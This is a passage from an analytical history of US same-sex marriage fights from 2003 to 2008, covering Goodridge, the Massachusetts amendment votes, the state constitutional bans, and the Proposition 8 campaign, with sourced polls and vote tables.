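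The dissenters had the better argument under the rational basis test as courts usually apply it. A law normally passes if there is any conceivable justification for it, even without evidence, but Marshall faulted the state for producing no evidence. Her stronger point was that the ban did not serve its stated purpose, since it is hard to see how refusing a licence to two women would persuade a man and a woman to marry.

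Cordy also trusted the political process more than its record justified. He cited three decades of progress on gay rights as proof that legislators could respond to changing views. But in the 1990s supporters had brought domestic partnership bills to the legislature year after year, and all had failed.

### The civil unions bill and the first weddings

The court redefined civil marriage as "the voluntary union of two persons as spouses, to the exclusion of all others". It delayed its judgment for 180 days so that legislators could take any action they thought appropriate. Some read this as an invitation to create civil unions, as Vermont had. In December the state Senate gave preliminary approval to a civil unions bill and asked the justices whether it would satisfy the ruling. According to an Associated Press report in the Sun Journal, Senate President Robert Travaglini wanted clarification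 because legal experts disagreed about the ruling.

On February 3, 2004, the justices told the Senate, again by four to three, that civil unions would not be enough, according to Gay City News' *Court Orders Marriage, Not Civil Unions*. The majority wrote in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Opinions of the Justices to the Senate* (2004) that a separate name would mark same-sex couples as second-class citizens, even if every state benefit were identical. Justice Sosman, in the minority, called the dispute a "squabble over the name to be used". She wrote that *Goodridge* had concerned a law that gave these couples nothing, while the bill gave them everything the state could. The majority replied that the bill's sponsors would hardly have worked so hard to withhold the word "marriage" if leaving it out carried no message.

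That answer ruled out a compromise by statute. Opponents now needed a constitutional amendment, which could not reach voters before November 2006. Governor Mitt Romney, a Republican, wanted the court to postpone the weddings until then, but the state's attorney general, Thomas Reilly, refused to make the request.

Cambridge opened its city hall at one minute past midnight on May 17, 2004, and 262 couples received licences there. All seven plaintiff couples married that day. In the first week, 2,468 same-sex couples applied across the state. Romney kept out most couples from other states by invoking a 1913 law against marriages that would be void in the couple's home state. The legislature repealed that law in 2008.

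### What Massachusetts residents told pollsters

Supporters of same-sex marriage had a narrow lead before the ruling. In April 2003, a Boston Globe/WBZ-TV poll found 50% in favor of legalization and 44% against, The Advocate (2003) reported. Just after the ruling, 50% agreed with it and 38% did not, while 53% opposed a constitutional ban, according to a Globe article quoted in Eschaton's blog post *Defying CW* (2003). In December, a University of Massachusetts poll found 51% for legalization and 41% against, according to Lawler's critical commentary *Junk social science* (2003).

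In February 2004, a Globe poll found 35% in favor of same-sex marriage and 53% opposed, compared with 48% in favor and 43% opposed in an earlier poll, according to Gospel Herald's *Poll Shows Increased Opposition to Same-Sex Marriage in Massachusetts*. The pollster, Gerry Chervinsky, called the change a backlash against the ruling. A sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five points, but a thirteen-point fall in support is too large to dismiss as chance.

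Chervinsky's explanation does not fit the timing very well, because support held up for weeks after the ruling. Between the December and February polls, the justices rejected civil unions, legislators debated a same-sex marriage ban live on television, and San Francisco's mayor began issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples. Arline Isaacson, a lobbyist for the Massachusetts Gay and Lesbian Political Caucus, told the Globe that the San Francisco weddings "arguably made things worse here" (quoted in The Advocate, 2004). The rejection of civil unions is at least as plausible a cause of the decline, since it removed the option many moderates preferred.

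Ten months after the first weddings, Catholics in the state opposed same-sex marriage by only 49% to 44%, and Protestants were split, according to a Globe poll of 501 adults described in Mass Marrier's *Voters on S-S Marriage* (2005). By that spring, the vast majority of residents told pollsters that the marriages had not harmed the quality of life in the state, Keck notes in *Beyond Backlash*. Residents who saw no harm could still oppose same-sex marriage, but opponents could no longer rely so easily on predictions of harm.

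### The votes in the joint session, 2002 to 2007

Opponents had started work on an amendment before the ruling. In 2001 they gathered enough signatures for an initiative that would have banned same-sex marriage and any legal equivalent. By July 2002 its sponsors also had the support of the 50 legislators they needed to win the first of two votes in the legislature. Senate President Tom Birmingham, who was presiding, moved to adjourn before the joint session could vote. His motion passed 137 to 53, and the initiative died. Isaacson later said that her side would have been "massacred" in a popular vote.

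After *Goodridge*, legislators proposed amendments of their own, which needed 101 votes each time. In February 2004 the joint session rejected three versions in two days. In March it narrowly approved a compromise that banned same-sex marriage but established civil unions. Few legislators liked it, and some had backed it at earlier stages solely to block a stricter ban.

| Date | Question | Yes | No | Result |
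|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 12, 2004 | Ban on same-sex marriage, neutral on civil unions | 94 | 103 | Failed |
| March 2004 | Ban on same-sex marriage, with civil unions | 105 | 92 | Passed first vote |
| September 14, 2005 | Same amendment, second vote | 39 | 157 | Failed |
| July 12, 2006 | Postpone the new initiative until after the election | 100 | 91 | Postponed |
| November 9, 2006 | Recess until January 2 without voting on it | 109 | 87 | Recessed |
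| January 2, 2007 | New initiative, first vote (50 needed) | 62 | 132 | Advanced |
| June 14, 2007 | New initiative, second vote (50 needed) | 45 | 151 | Failed |

Many legislators feared losing their seats, as colleagues in Vermont had. But in the 2004 elections, by Keck's count, supporters of same-sex marriage survived all seven primary challenges they faced, unseated two opponents and won three open seats. They gained three more seats in special elections in early 2005. Meanwhile, Salvatore DiMasi, who backed same-sex marriage, had replaced Thomas Finneran, an opponent, as speaker of the House.

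The compromise amendment then failed, with 157 legislators voting against it. Brian Lees, a Republican senator who had co-sponsored it, withdrew his support because the weddings had begun and "life has not changed" for anyone else. But the 157 votes greatly overstate support for same-sex marriage. Most legislators who opposed same-sex marriage also voted no, because they now hoped to pass a stricter ban by initiative.

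The new initiative would have limited future marriages to a man and a woman, leaving about 8,000 existing same-sex marriages intact. Its sponsors, who included Romney, collected 170,000 signatures, almost three times as many as they needed. Some paid collectors later admitted that signers had been misled. Bonauto's organization argued that the constitution did not allow an initiative to reverse a court decision. In July 2006 the Supreme Judicial Court unanimously let the initiative go ahead, reasoning that a rule for future marriages did not reverse *Goodridge*.

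Legislators who opposed the initiative twice put off a vote. Romney sued, and on December 27 the same court ruled unanimously, in an opinion by Greaney, that legislators had a constitutional duty to vote on the merits but that the court had no power to make them do so. Isaacson still urged legislators to adjourn, warning that the amendment would reach the ballot and "likely pass". They voted six days after the ruling, and the initiative passed the threshold by twelve votes.

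A new legislature took up the initiative in June 2007. Deval Patrick, a Democrat who supported same-sex marriage, had succeeded Romney as governor, and he and legislative leaders lobbied hard against it. The initiative's backers accused them of offering jobs and trading votes, and Patrick said he had offered some legislators help with their re-election. Nine legislators who had voted yes in January, seven Democrats and two Republicans, now voted no. Keck also attributes these changes to pressure from married gay constituents. If five of the nine had voted yes again, Massachusetts would have voted on same-sex marriage in November 2008.

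### Why Massachusetts did not follow Hawaii

Same-sex couples in Massachusetts could marry six months after *Goodridge*, two and a half years before the earliest possible popular vote. In Hawaii, no same-sex couple had married when voters overruled their court. Time alone does not explain the difference between the two states, because Hawaii's vote came five and a half years after *Baehr*, while the last attempt to reverse *Goodridge* failed after less than four.

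Opinion in Massachusetts was also friendlier from the start than in Hawaii, where an August 1996 poll found 72% against legal marriage for same-sex couples. Even so, if Massachusetts had been able to amend its constitution as quickly as California, opponents could have forced a vote in 2004, when the February poll suggests they would probably have won. The slow amendment procedure prevented a vote that year. The legal scholar Michael Klarman argues that *Goodridge* set back the cause of same-sex marriage by provoking opponents, and voters in other states were adding bans to their constitutions. In Massachusetts, however, the ruling's defenders gained ground at nearly every election.

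The evidence that opinion shifted is stronger for legislators than for the public. In December 2006, Isaacson still expected to lose a statewide vote.

That expectation strengthened the opponents' complaint. In early 2004 the coalition campaigning for an amendment said many citizens believed the court had "usurped the power of the legislature", as quoted in Crosswalk's *Voters Want a Say in Protecting Traditional Marriage*. By 2007 opponents were also complaining about the legislature. The state's four Catholic bishops wrote that the debate "should not be reserved only to lawyers and lawmakers", since every citizen had a stake in the family.

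Defenders of the outcome replied that Massachusetts had followed its own constitution, which deliberately gives elected legislators a say before an initiative reaches the ballot. This reply is persuasive for the June 2007 vote, because the threshold for advancing an initiative was low and three-quarters of the legislators, who had faced election seven months earlier, voted no.

It is much weaker for 2002, when legislators adjourned to avoid a vote their side would have lost. If the first initiative had received the fifty votes it needed that year and again in the next legislature, Massachusetts would have voted on it in November 2004, six months after the first weddings.

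## The state constitutional bans of 2004 to 2006

Massachusetts legislators kept the question off the ballot, but thirteen other states voted on same-sex marriage in 2004, and all thirteen banned it in their constitutions. Most already banned it by statute, but after *Goodridge*, opponents wanted a ban that their state courts could not strike down.

Missouri voted first, on August 3. Vicky Hartzler, who led the campaign there, said "we the people value traditional marriage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missouri Voters Ban Same-Sex Marriage*. Louisiana followed in September, and eleven more states voted on November 2. The November figures below come from the Initiative & Referendum Institute's *2004 Election Summary* (2004), except Georgia's, which is the final count and a point lower than the summary's figure.

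| State | Who put it on the ballot | Yes vote | Also bars civil unions or similar status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Petition | 57% | No |
| Michigan | Petition | 59% | Yes |
| Ohio | Petition | 62% | Yes |
| Utah | Legislature | 66% | Yes |
| Montana | Petition | 67% | No |
| Missouri | Legislature | 71% | No |
| North Dakota | Petition | 73% | Yes |
| Arkansas | Petition | 75% | Yes |
| Kentucky | Legislature | 75% | Yes |
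| Georgia | Legislature | 76% | Yes |
| Oklahoma | Legislature | 76% | Yes |
| Louisiana | Legislature | 78% | Yes |
| Mississippi | Legislature | 86% | No |

Nine of the thirteen amendments passed in 2004 went beyond marriage. McKnight (2005) lists only eight in *Features of State Same-Sex Marriage Constitutional Amendments*, leaving out Arkansas, whose amendment also rules out any legal status "substantially similar" to marriage. The broader wording had no obvious effect on the vote, since the most popular and least popular amendments of the year were both limited to marriage. A Louisiana judge struck down that state's amendment because it combined marriage and civil unions in a single question to voters. The state's supreme court rejected that argument in January 2005 and restored the amendment.

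### What Michigan voted for

Michigan's amendment shows why the Louisiana complaint was serious. It made the union of one man and one woman "the only agreement recognized as a marriage or similar union for any purpose". In 2004 several public employers in Michigan, including the University of Michigan and the city of Kalamazoo, insured their employees' same-sex partners. Voters had to guess whether the amendment would end this coverage.

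Eric Doster, the lawyer for Citizens for the Protection of Marriage, the committee behind the initiative, told the state board that certifies petitions that a public employer could offer benefits to anyone, and "it could be your cat". The committee's campaign director told USA Today that the measure had "nothing to do with taking benefits away", but the state's Civil Rights Commission warned that it would take them away. In an August poll of 705 likely voters, 50% favored the amendment and 41% opposed it, but 65% disapproved of barring cities and counties from providing partner benefits, and 63% disapproved of barring state universities from doing so.

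Michigan's amendment passed. In March 2005 the attorney general declared Kalamazoo's policy of insuring employees' same-sex partners unconstitutional, and employees and their partners sued. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled against them, five to two, in *National Pride at Work Inc v Governor of Michigan* (2008). Justice Stephen Markman reasoned that an employer that insures someone because of a partnership has recognized that partnership. He found the partnership "similar" to marriage because Michigan had no other legal relationship defined by both the sex of the partners and the absence of a close blood tie. He also held that the amendment's words "for any purpose" covered health insurance.

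Justice Marilyn Kelly replied in dissent that a couple who share one benefit out of hundreds do not have something similar to a marriage. She also thought Markman had attached the phrase "for any purpose" to the wrong word. In her reading, it described how the state might recognize a union and could not make a union similar to marriage when it was not. She was angriest at the committee, which had by then told the court that the amendment's "plain language" prohibited the benefits. She wrote that the committee had either misled the voters or was now misleading the judges.

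Markman answered that people had voted on the amendment, not on a brochure, and that they had heard both sides. That is a reasonable way to read a constitution but a poor way to find out what a majority wanted. The poll suggests that most voters wanted to ban same-sex marriage and leave the insurance alone, a choice the ballot did not offer. The poll was taken three months before the vote by a firm that worked mostly for Democrats, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

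The lawsuit involved 21 families (JURIST, *Michigan Supreme Court rules against same-sex partner benefits*, 2008). The University of Michigan already had a way around the ruling, because after the lower court's decision in 2007 it had begun to insure "other qualified adults" who shared a home with an employee (University of Michigan, 2008).

### The case for voting yes

The campaigns relied mostly on slogans, while philosophers made the fullest case for limiting marriage to a man and a woman. John Finnis and Robert George developed that case in the 1990s, and its best-known statement is *What Is Marriage?* (2010), by Sherif Girgis, George and Ryan Anderson.

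Girgis and his co-authors call marriage a comprehensive union, which joins two people in body as well as in mind. In their view, two bodies truly unite only in the kind of act that can produce a child, so marriage requires a man and a woman. They also argue that marriage is exclusive and meant to last because a child needs its parents to stay together, which gives the state a reason to promote marriage that it does not have for friendship. They argue that the rival view, in which marriage is a deep emotional commitment between adults, cannot explain why marriage should involve only two people, last for life, or concern the government at all. They expected that if the law taught the rival view, the rules of marriage would weaken and more fathers would drift away from their children. Justice Cordy had the same worry in his *Goodridge* dissent.

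The standard objection is that the state marries couples who cannot have children. Girgis and his co-authors reply that an infertile couple's union is still of the procreative kind, just as a baseball team that never wins is still a baseball team because it is organized to win. The law professor Andrew Koppelman had already compared a sterile person's organs to an unloaded gun, which is not suited to shooting anyone. Koppelman's position is stronger as a matter of civil law, for the reasons Marshall gave in *Goodridge*.

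The prediction that same-sex marriage would weaken the rules of marriage was a claim about behavior, and nobody could test it in November 2004, when Massachusetts had had only six months of same-sex weddings. The writer Jonathan Rauch predicted the reverse that year. He argued that gay couples who married would strengthen the expectation that couples should marry, while new, partial forms of marriage open to everyone would weaken it. Twenty years later, Benjamin Karney, Melanie Zaber and colleagues at the RAND Corporation reviewed the research and found no consistent sign that same-sex marriage had reduced marriage or increased divorce between men and women.

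Many voters supported the bans because they believed that God had instituted marriage and that no government could redefine it. This belief did not depend on any prediction about the effects of same-sex marriage. Critics said that a law for people of every faith and none should not rest on one group's doctrine. Believers could answer that American campaigners against slavery and segregation had also argued from scripture. For a gay couple, the difference was that this doctrine restricted them but not the people who voted for it.

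Distrust of judges was a theme of every campaign. In his January 2004 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush warned against judges who "insist on forcing their arbitrary will on the people". The Senate Republican Policy Committee, in *The Battle Over the Future of Marriage* (2004), wrote that the Massachusetts court had "forced" same-sex marriage on the state and that other courts were ignoring what states had done to protect marriage. The complaint carried weight in a state where a bare majority of judges might overrule voters and legislators.

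The argument about judges does not explain the form the amendments took. Hawaii's 1998 amendment had left the question to legislators, but all thirteen amendments of 2004 bound legislators as well as judges, as Alaska's had. Most sponsors wanted to ban same-sex marriage itself, and the argument about judges helped them do it.

### The Federal Marriage Amendment

Bush endorsed a federal constitutional amendment in February 2004, days after San Francisco began marrying same-sex couples. Senator Wayne Allard and Representative Marilyn Musgrave, both Colorado Republicans, sponsored it. The amendment would have limited marriage nationwide to a man and a woman, and barred courts from interpreting any state or federal constitution to require marriage or its legal incidents for anyone else.

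The proposed federal constitutional amendment banning same-sex marriage never came close to passing Congress. In July 2004 it got 48 of the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. The House voted for it in September by 227 to 186, well short of the required two-thirds. In 2006 the Senate voted 49 to 48 to end debate, again short of 60, and the House voted for the amendment by 236 to 187, again short of two-thirds. Senator John McCain, a Republican who supported a ban in his home state of Arizona, opposed the federal one because it would take from the states an authority they had always had.

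His objection exposes a tension in the opponents' case. The state campaigns asked that the people of each state decide, but the federal amendment would have stopped the people of Massachusetts from choosing same-sex marriage even by popular vote.

### Did Ohio's ban re-elect Bush?

Bush beat John Kerry in 2004 by carrying Ohio, which he won by about 118,600 votes. On the same day, Ohioans approved their ban by 3,329,335 to 2,065,462. Commentators quickly concluded that the ban had brought out religious conservatives who also voted for Bush. ABC News' *Was Same-Sex Marriage Partly to Blame for Kerry Loss?* reported that turnout among Ohio's conservatives had risen five points since 2000. In a national exit poll, 22% of voters named "moral values" as their main concern, and 80% of those voted for Bush.

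If this account were true, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere and Charles Stewart wrote in Boston Review, Kerry could blame his defeat on Chief Justice Marshall. They thought it was false, and the national figures support them. Taylor (2006), in *Wedge Issues on the Ballot*, compared the eleven states that voted in November with the country:

| Measure | Eleven states with a ban on the ballot | Comparison |
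|---|---|---|
| Rise in turnout, 2000 to 2004 | 18.4% | 16% nationally; 18.9% in all states Bush won |
| Change in Bush's share of the vote | +2 points | +3 points nationally |
| States Bush carried in 2004 | 9 | The same 9 in 2000 |

Matthew Dowd, a Bush campaign strategist quoted in The Dish's *Were Anti-Marriage Equality Initiatives Decisive In 2004?* (2012), said conservative turnout had risen five points nationally. Slate's *The Gay Marriage Myth* (2004) reported that Bush's lead among voters who cared most about moral issues was no larger in 2004 than in 2000. Ansolabehere and Stewart thought the bans had mobilized both sides and might even have helped Kerry. According to a commentary from the conservative Ashbrook Center, four of the twelve states where Kerry improved most on Al Gore's result had a ban on the ballot, compared with two of Bush's best twelve.

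Besides affecting turnout, a ballot measure could change what people think about when they choose a president. Donovan, Tolbert and Smith (2008) tested this in *Priming Presidential Votes by Direct Democracy*, using Pew polls from August and October 2004. In August, people in the thirteen states were no more likely than others to call gay marriage a very important issue. By October they were somewhat more likely to, and the gap was larger among people less interested in the campaign. In their model, an estimated 41% of people with little interest called it very important in the thirteen states, compared with 19% elsewhere. Among those with no interest, the estimates were 50% and 16%.

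Gay marriage also weighed more in the votes of people in states with a ban on the ballot. Donovan and his colleagues estimated that a typical independent voter who thought the issue very important had a 69% chance of backing Bush in those states and a 53% chance elsewhere. For an independent who did not, the chance was 44% in those states and 49% elsewhere. About two-thirds of voters did not think the issue very important, so the second difference would cancel much of the first, and both estimates have wide margins of error. They showed that the measures made some people think about marriage when they voted, but not that Bush gained votes overall.

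It is harder to rule out that the marriage ban helped Bush in Ohio. Taylor found that his share of the vote there rose from 9% to 16% among Black voters and from 52% to 69% among people who went to church more than once a week, much larger gains than he made nationally. But those are small groups in an exit poll, and his campaign was organizing through Ohio's churches regardless of the ban. The political scientist Simon Jackman, cited by the Cato Institute, found no clear relationship across Ohio's counties between support for the ban and Bush's gains.

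Republicans were divided over Ohio's ban. The state's governor and both its senators, all Republicans, opposed it, Baptist News Global reported, because they feared it would hurt the state's economy. Still, Kerry would have become president if about 59,300 Ohio voters, roughly one in a hundred, had switched to him, and none of these methods can detect an effect that small. The claim that the bans carried the country for Bush is wrong, but the claim that Ohio's ban won him that state is unproven and probably can't be tested.

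### Kansas to Arizona, 2005 and 2006

The bans kept winning. Kansas approved one in April 2005 with 70% of the vote, Texas in November with 76%, and Alabama the following June with 81%. Eight more states voted in November 2006, and seven of them said yes:

| State | Yes vote, November 2006 |
|---|---|
| Tennessee | 81% |
| South Carolina | 78% |
| Idaho | 63% |
| Wisconsin | 59% |
| Virginia | 57% |
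| Colorado | 55% |
| South Dakota | 52% |
| Arizona | 48% (failed) |

Section 15-A of Virginia's constitution, approved by voters in 2006, was among the broadest bans. It forbade the state to recognize any "union, partnership, or other legal status" that carried the rights or obligations of marriage. Colorado voters rejected a proposal for domestic partnerships on the same day.

Arizona's Proposition 107 failed by 53,709 votes out of nearly 1.5 million. Like Michigan's amendment, it would have banned any legal status "similar to that of marriage" for unmarried people. The opposing campaign, Arizona Together, hardly mentioned gay couples and made benefits the main issue. It talked about unmarried men and women, many of them retired, who might lose health coverage or the right to visit each other in hospital. In Michigan, the sponsors had told voters that benefits were safe.

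Two years after Arizona voters became the first to reject a ban, its sponsors came back with an amendment that covered marriage alone, and 56% of voters approved it. Together, the two results indicate that most voters opposed same-sex marriage, but that many of them did not want to deny unmarried couples all other legal recognition.

### Minority rights at the ballot box

Losing so many votes in a row gave gay Americans a grievance against direct democracy that political scientists had already begun to study. Barbara Gamble's *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote* (1997) collected three decades of state and local votes on housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, AIDS policy and official-English laws. Voters approved more than three-quarters of the measures that restricted civil rights, compared with about a third of all initiatives and popular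 referendums.

The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of direct voting. Sponsors choose which measures to bring, and they have good reason to choose ones they expect to win. Gamble also did not compare voters' decisions with those legislators would have made. Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler replied in 1998 that minorities lost more often in small places than in large ones, as James Madison would have expected. Zoltan Hajnal and colleagues found in 2002 that Black, Latino and Asian American voters in California were on the winning side of propositions nearly as often as white voters. That is reassuring about taxes and bonds, which make up most propositions, but much less so about votes on a minority's own rights.

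In *Lose, Win, or Draw?*, Donald Haider-Markel, Alana Querze and Kara Lindaman (2007) examined ballot contests on gay rights and sided with Gamble, finding that the gay rights side lost far more often than it won. The marriage bans are a more complicated case, because elected legislators had put seven of the thirteen 2004 amendments on the ballot. Georgia and Mississippi would have had the same ban by statute under a purely representative system.

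*Gay Rights in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2009) compared state law with public opinion on eight policies, including marriage, civil unions, adoption and job discrimination. Few polls interview enough people in each state to measure opinion there, so Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips pooled many national polls, modelled how opinion varied with people's characteristics and where they lived, and weighted the results to match each state's population. Gay rights laws were more common in states where more people supported them. Many states still lacked policies that most of their residents supported, and where law and majority opinion disagreed, the law was usually more conservative. Laws against job discrimination had majority support almost everywhere, but fewer than half the states had one.

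Majority opinion was the obstacle to same-sex marriage in the mid-2000s, when the bans matched what most people in most states wanted. On job discrimination, gay people's problem was instead that legislators did not pass the protections that most people told pollsters they wanted. A popular vote would not always have helped, though. Maine's voters repealed a law against such discrimination in 1998 and did not let one stand until 2005.

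Patrick Egan, a political scientist at New York University, compared surveys taken before more than thirty ballot measures on marriage with the results. On average, the vote for a ban was about seven points higher than in the polls, while the vote against it was about the same. In Michigan, for example, August polling found 50% for the amendment, 41% against and 9% undecided, and it passed by 59% to 41%.

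People may have hidden their views from interviewers, or undecided voters may have preferred to keep the law as they knew it. Either way, a campaign against a ban that led by 48% to 45% in an October poll should have expected to lose. In those years, a close poll on a ban suggested that the ban would pass.

### The health studies

Mark Hatzenbuehler and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how the bans affected the mental health of the people they covered. They used a federal survey in which trained interviewers assessed 34,653 adults for psychiatric disorders in 2001 and 2002 and again in 2004 and 2005. A wave of bans passed between the two rounds. Among lesbian, gay and bisexual people in states that passed bans, mood disorders rose by 37%, alcohol disorders by 42% and generalized anxiety disorder by 248%. These disorders did not rise significantly among lesbian, gay and bisexual people in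 other states, and heterosexuals in the states with bans had no increase of similar size.

The study has a strong design because it followed the same people over time, and its comparison with heterosexuals makes a general decline in mental health in those states an unlikely explanation. But only 577 people in the whole survey identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual, and fewer still lived in states with new bans. Generalized anxiety disorder was rare at the start, so a modest number of new cases could more than triple its rate. The survey asked about sexual orientation only in the second round. It also cannot separate the effects of the bans from those of the months of campaigning before them, and the campaigns may have done more of the harm.

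Julia Raifman and colleagues (2017) studied the effect of allowing same-sex marriage. Using surveys of 762,678 high school students from 1999 to 2015, they compared the change in suicide attempts in 32 states that adopted same-sex marriage with the change over the same years in 15 that had not. The share of students who reported an attempt in the past year fell by 0.6 percentage points more in the states that adopted it, from 8.6%. Among gay, lesbian, bisexual and questioning students it fell by 4 points more, from 28.5%. The researchers estimated that this amounted to about 134,000 fewer adolescents attempting suicide each year.

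The confidence interval for all students only just excludes zero, and the estimate for gay students rests on the minority of states that asked about sexual orientation. The analysis is also valid only if the two groups of states would otherwise have followed the same path. Mark Anderson, Kyutaro Matsuzawa and Joseph Sabia (2021) reanalyzed the same family of surveys with two more years of data and found little evidence that legalization had reduced suicide attempts among gay teenagers. They found some sign that these teenagers' mental health got worse where courts had imposed legalization, which they attributed to a reaction from the people around them. Hatzenbuehler's evidence that bans did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that allowing same-sex marriage prevented suicide attempts, and the figure of 134,000 is not a reliable measure of the harm done by each year's delay.

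## Proposition 8 and the ballot fights in Iowa, Maine and other states, 2008 to 2012

Between 2004 and 2006, voters banned same-sex marriage in states where no court had ever allowed it. In November 2008, California's voters became the first to ban it in a state where same-sex couples could already marry. The state's supreme court had opened marriage to them that May, and an estimated 18,000 couples had married by the time of the vote.

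California's voters and legislators had disagreed about marriage for years. Legislators created domestic partnerships in 1999 and expanded them to include nearly every right the state gave married couples. In 2005 and 2007 they passed bills allowing same-sex marriage (Lewis and Gossett 2011, *Why Did Californians Pass Proposition 8?*), but Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed both.

Even without the vetoes, the bills would have conflicted with Proposition 22, an initiative statute passed in 2000 that legislators could not repeal without voter approval. Supporters of same-sex marriage argued that the statute covered only marriages from other states. In 2008 the California Supreme Court rejected that reading, which meant the legislature could not have legalized same-sex marriage on its own.

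### *In re Marriage Cases*

The case grew out of the weddings that San Francisco's mayor, Gavin Newsom, allowed in February 2004. The state supreme court halted them after a month and later voided about 4,000 marriages, because city officials had no authority to decide that a statute was unconstitutional. The justices did not rule on whether the statute was constitutional, and the city and a number of couples sued to settle that question. A trial judge ruled for them in 2005, but an appeals court ruled against them in 2006. On May 15, 2008, the supreme court ruled for them, four to three.

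Domestic partners in California already had almost all the rights of marriage under state law, so the dispute was over the word "marriage." The Massachusetts justices had faced the same question when their state's Senate asked them about civil unions. California's attorney general argued that constitutional rights protect substance, and that a different label left the substance unchanged.

In the California Supreme Court's *In re Marriage Cases*, Chief Justice Ronald George began with the right to marry. In Hawaii, Levinson had let tradition decide what that right covered, which excluded same-sex couples. George rejected that approach because in *Perez v. Sharp* (1948), nineteen years before *Loving*, his court had struck down a ban on interracial marriage that dated from the state's founding. He defined the right as the chance to form an officially recognized family with the same dignity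 as any other. He reasoned that reserving the name "marriage" for opposite-sex couples and creating a new one for same-sex couples put that equal dignity at serious risk.

George then turned to equal protection. He rejected the sex discrimination argument that had won in Hawaii, but held that sexual orientation, like race, sex and religion, was a suspect ground for treating people differently. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, which no state's highest court had used for sexual orientation before. The state wanted to keep the traditional definition of marriage, but he did not find that interest compelling. He reasoned that married couples would lose nothing if same-sex couples could marry too, while a separate name for same-sex unions could mark gay people as "second-class citizens".

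The dissenters' best argument was that the court had let the legislature indirectly repeal Proposition 22, an initiative that legislators had no power to repeal themselves. Justice Marvin Baxter pointed out that the majority had relied heavily on the legislature's gay rights laws to show that California now regarded same-sex couples as equals. He also thought gay Californians had won too much in Sacramento to count as a politically vulnerable minority.

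Justice Carol Corrigan favored same-sex marriage but did not think the constitution required it. "Californians should allow our gay and lesbian neighbors to call their unions marriage," she wrote, according to the Judicial Council of California's *California Supreme Court Rules in Marriage Cases* (2008). But a majority of voters had disagreed, and she wanted voters to decide the next step. She read the constitution as guaranteeing same-sex couples the legal benefits of marriage, which domestic partners already had, but not the name.

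Opponents asked the justices to delay the ruling until November, when Californians would probably vote on the question. The justices refused, and the ruling took effect on the afternoon of June 16. Del Martin and Phyllis Lyon, who had been together for more than fifty years, married in San Francisco that day, and Martin died in August.

### The Proposition 8 campaign

The sponsors of Proposition 8 had collected signatures while the case was pending and submitted them before the ruling. They wanted to insure against a loss in court, much as opponents in Massachusetts had in 2001. The measure repeated the fourteen words of Proposition 22, "Only marriage between a man and a woman is valid or recognized in California," but would put them in the state constitution.

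After the ruling, the same words would take away a right that couples were using. The attorney general changed the official title to "Eliminates Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and the sponsors sued unsuccessfully to change it back. The title may have mattered less than either side thought. In September, the Field Poll described the measure to half its sample as limiting marriage and to the other half as eliminating a right. Opposition was 52% with the first wording and 54.5% with the second, a difference too small to mean much.

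The two sides in the Proposition 8 campaign spent about $83 million in total, with opponents spending slightly more than supporters. It was probably the country's most expensive ballot campaign up to then. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints organized its members to telephone voters and knock on doors, according to a law school post from York University (2009), and those members gave a large share of the money.

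Two television advertisements for the measure did the most to shape the campaign. One showed Newsom telling a crowd that same-sex marriage was going to happen "whether you like it or not". In the other, a little girl came home from school with a picture book and told her mother she had learned that a prince could marry a prince. State education officials replied that the measure had nothing to do with schools. In October, though, a San Francisco first-grade class went to City Hall for their teacher's wedding to another woman, and the Yes campaign publicized the trip. Proposition 8 did not set any curriculum, but parents could reasonably expect schools to treat same-sex marriage as ordinary once it was legal, and some of them objected to that.

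The campaign against the measure called it "unfair and wrong" and rarely showed a gay couple. Critics later faulted the campaign for responding late and weakly to the advertisements about schools.

### Why the polls were wrong

In a Public Policy Institute of California poll released two weeks before the election (PPIC 2008), 52% of likely voters opposed Proposition 8 and 44% supported it. The measure passed with 52.3% of the vote, a margin of roughly 600,000.

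Many people on the losing side concluded that voters had lied to pollsters or that advertisements had changed their minds. Lewis and Gossett tested these and other explanations using 24 California surveys dating back to 1985. Voters who hid their views out of embarrassment would have hidden their opposition to same-sex marriage too, but in polls that asked both questions, more people opposed same-sex marriage than supported Proposition 8, usually by six to eight points. The campaign also did not change opinion on same-sex marriage itself. Support in PPIC's surveys was 43% in June 2006, 44% in June 2007 and 44% in October 2008.

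Barack Obama, then running for president, had publicly opposed same-sex marriage but also objected to writing a ban into the constitution. Few voters shared this position. Only 27% of those who preferred civil unions planned to vote against Proposition 8, hardly more than the 22% among people who wanted no legal recognition for same-sex couples.

Proposition 8 confused some voters because supporting same-sex marriage meant voting no. Between 11% and 25% of those who opposed same-sex marriage told pollsters they would vote no. The political organizer David Fleischer found the same confusion in the losing campaign's private polls. In *Behind the numbers of Prop. 8* (2010), he estimated that opinion was actually divided 54% to 46% against same-sex marriage, because most of the people who mistakenly voted against their own view were opponents who had voted no.

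His estimate may be too pessimistic. When PPIC asked 2,003 voters just after the election whether they favored same-sex marriage, 47% said yes and 48% said no. Lewis and Gossett also call their evidence for confusion weak, since the share of mismatched answers did not clearly fall as the election approached. Their main conclusion, which does not depend on voter confusion, is that Proposition 8 passed because most Californians who voted still did not support same-sex marriage.

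### Who voted for Proposition 8

PPIC's post-election survey gives the most detailed picture of the vote. PRRI's *Religious Voters and Proposition 8 Memo* (2011) breaks PPIC's data down further by religion.

| Group | Voted yes |
|---|---|
| White evangelicals | 88% |
| McCain voters | 85% |
| Republicans | 77% |
| Hispanic Catholics | 62% |
| No college degree | 62% |
| Latinos | 61% |
| White Catholics | 57% |
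| Independents | 52% |
| Whites | 50% |
| White mainline Protestants | 50% |
| College graduates | 43% |
| Democrats | 35% |
| Obama voters | 30% |
| No religion | 20% |

Most voters aged 55 and over supported Proposition 8, while younger voters leaned against it. Supporters were more likely than opponents to call the outcome very important, by 74% to 59%. Asked for their reasons, 63% of yes voters said marriage should be between a man and a woman, and 16% mentioned religion. Among no voters, 70% cited equal rights and freedoms.

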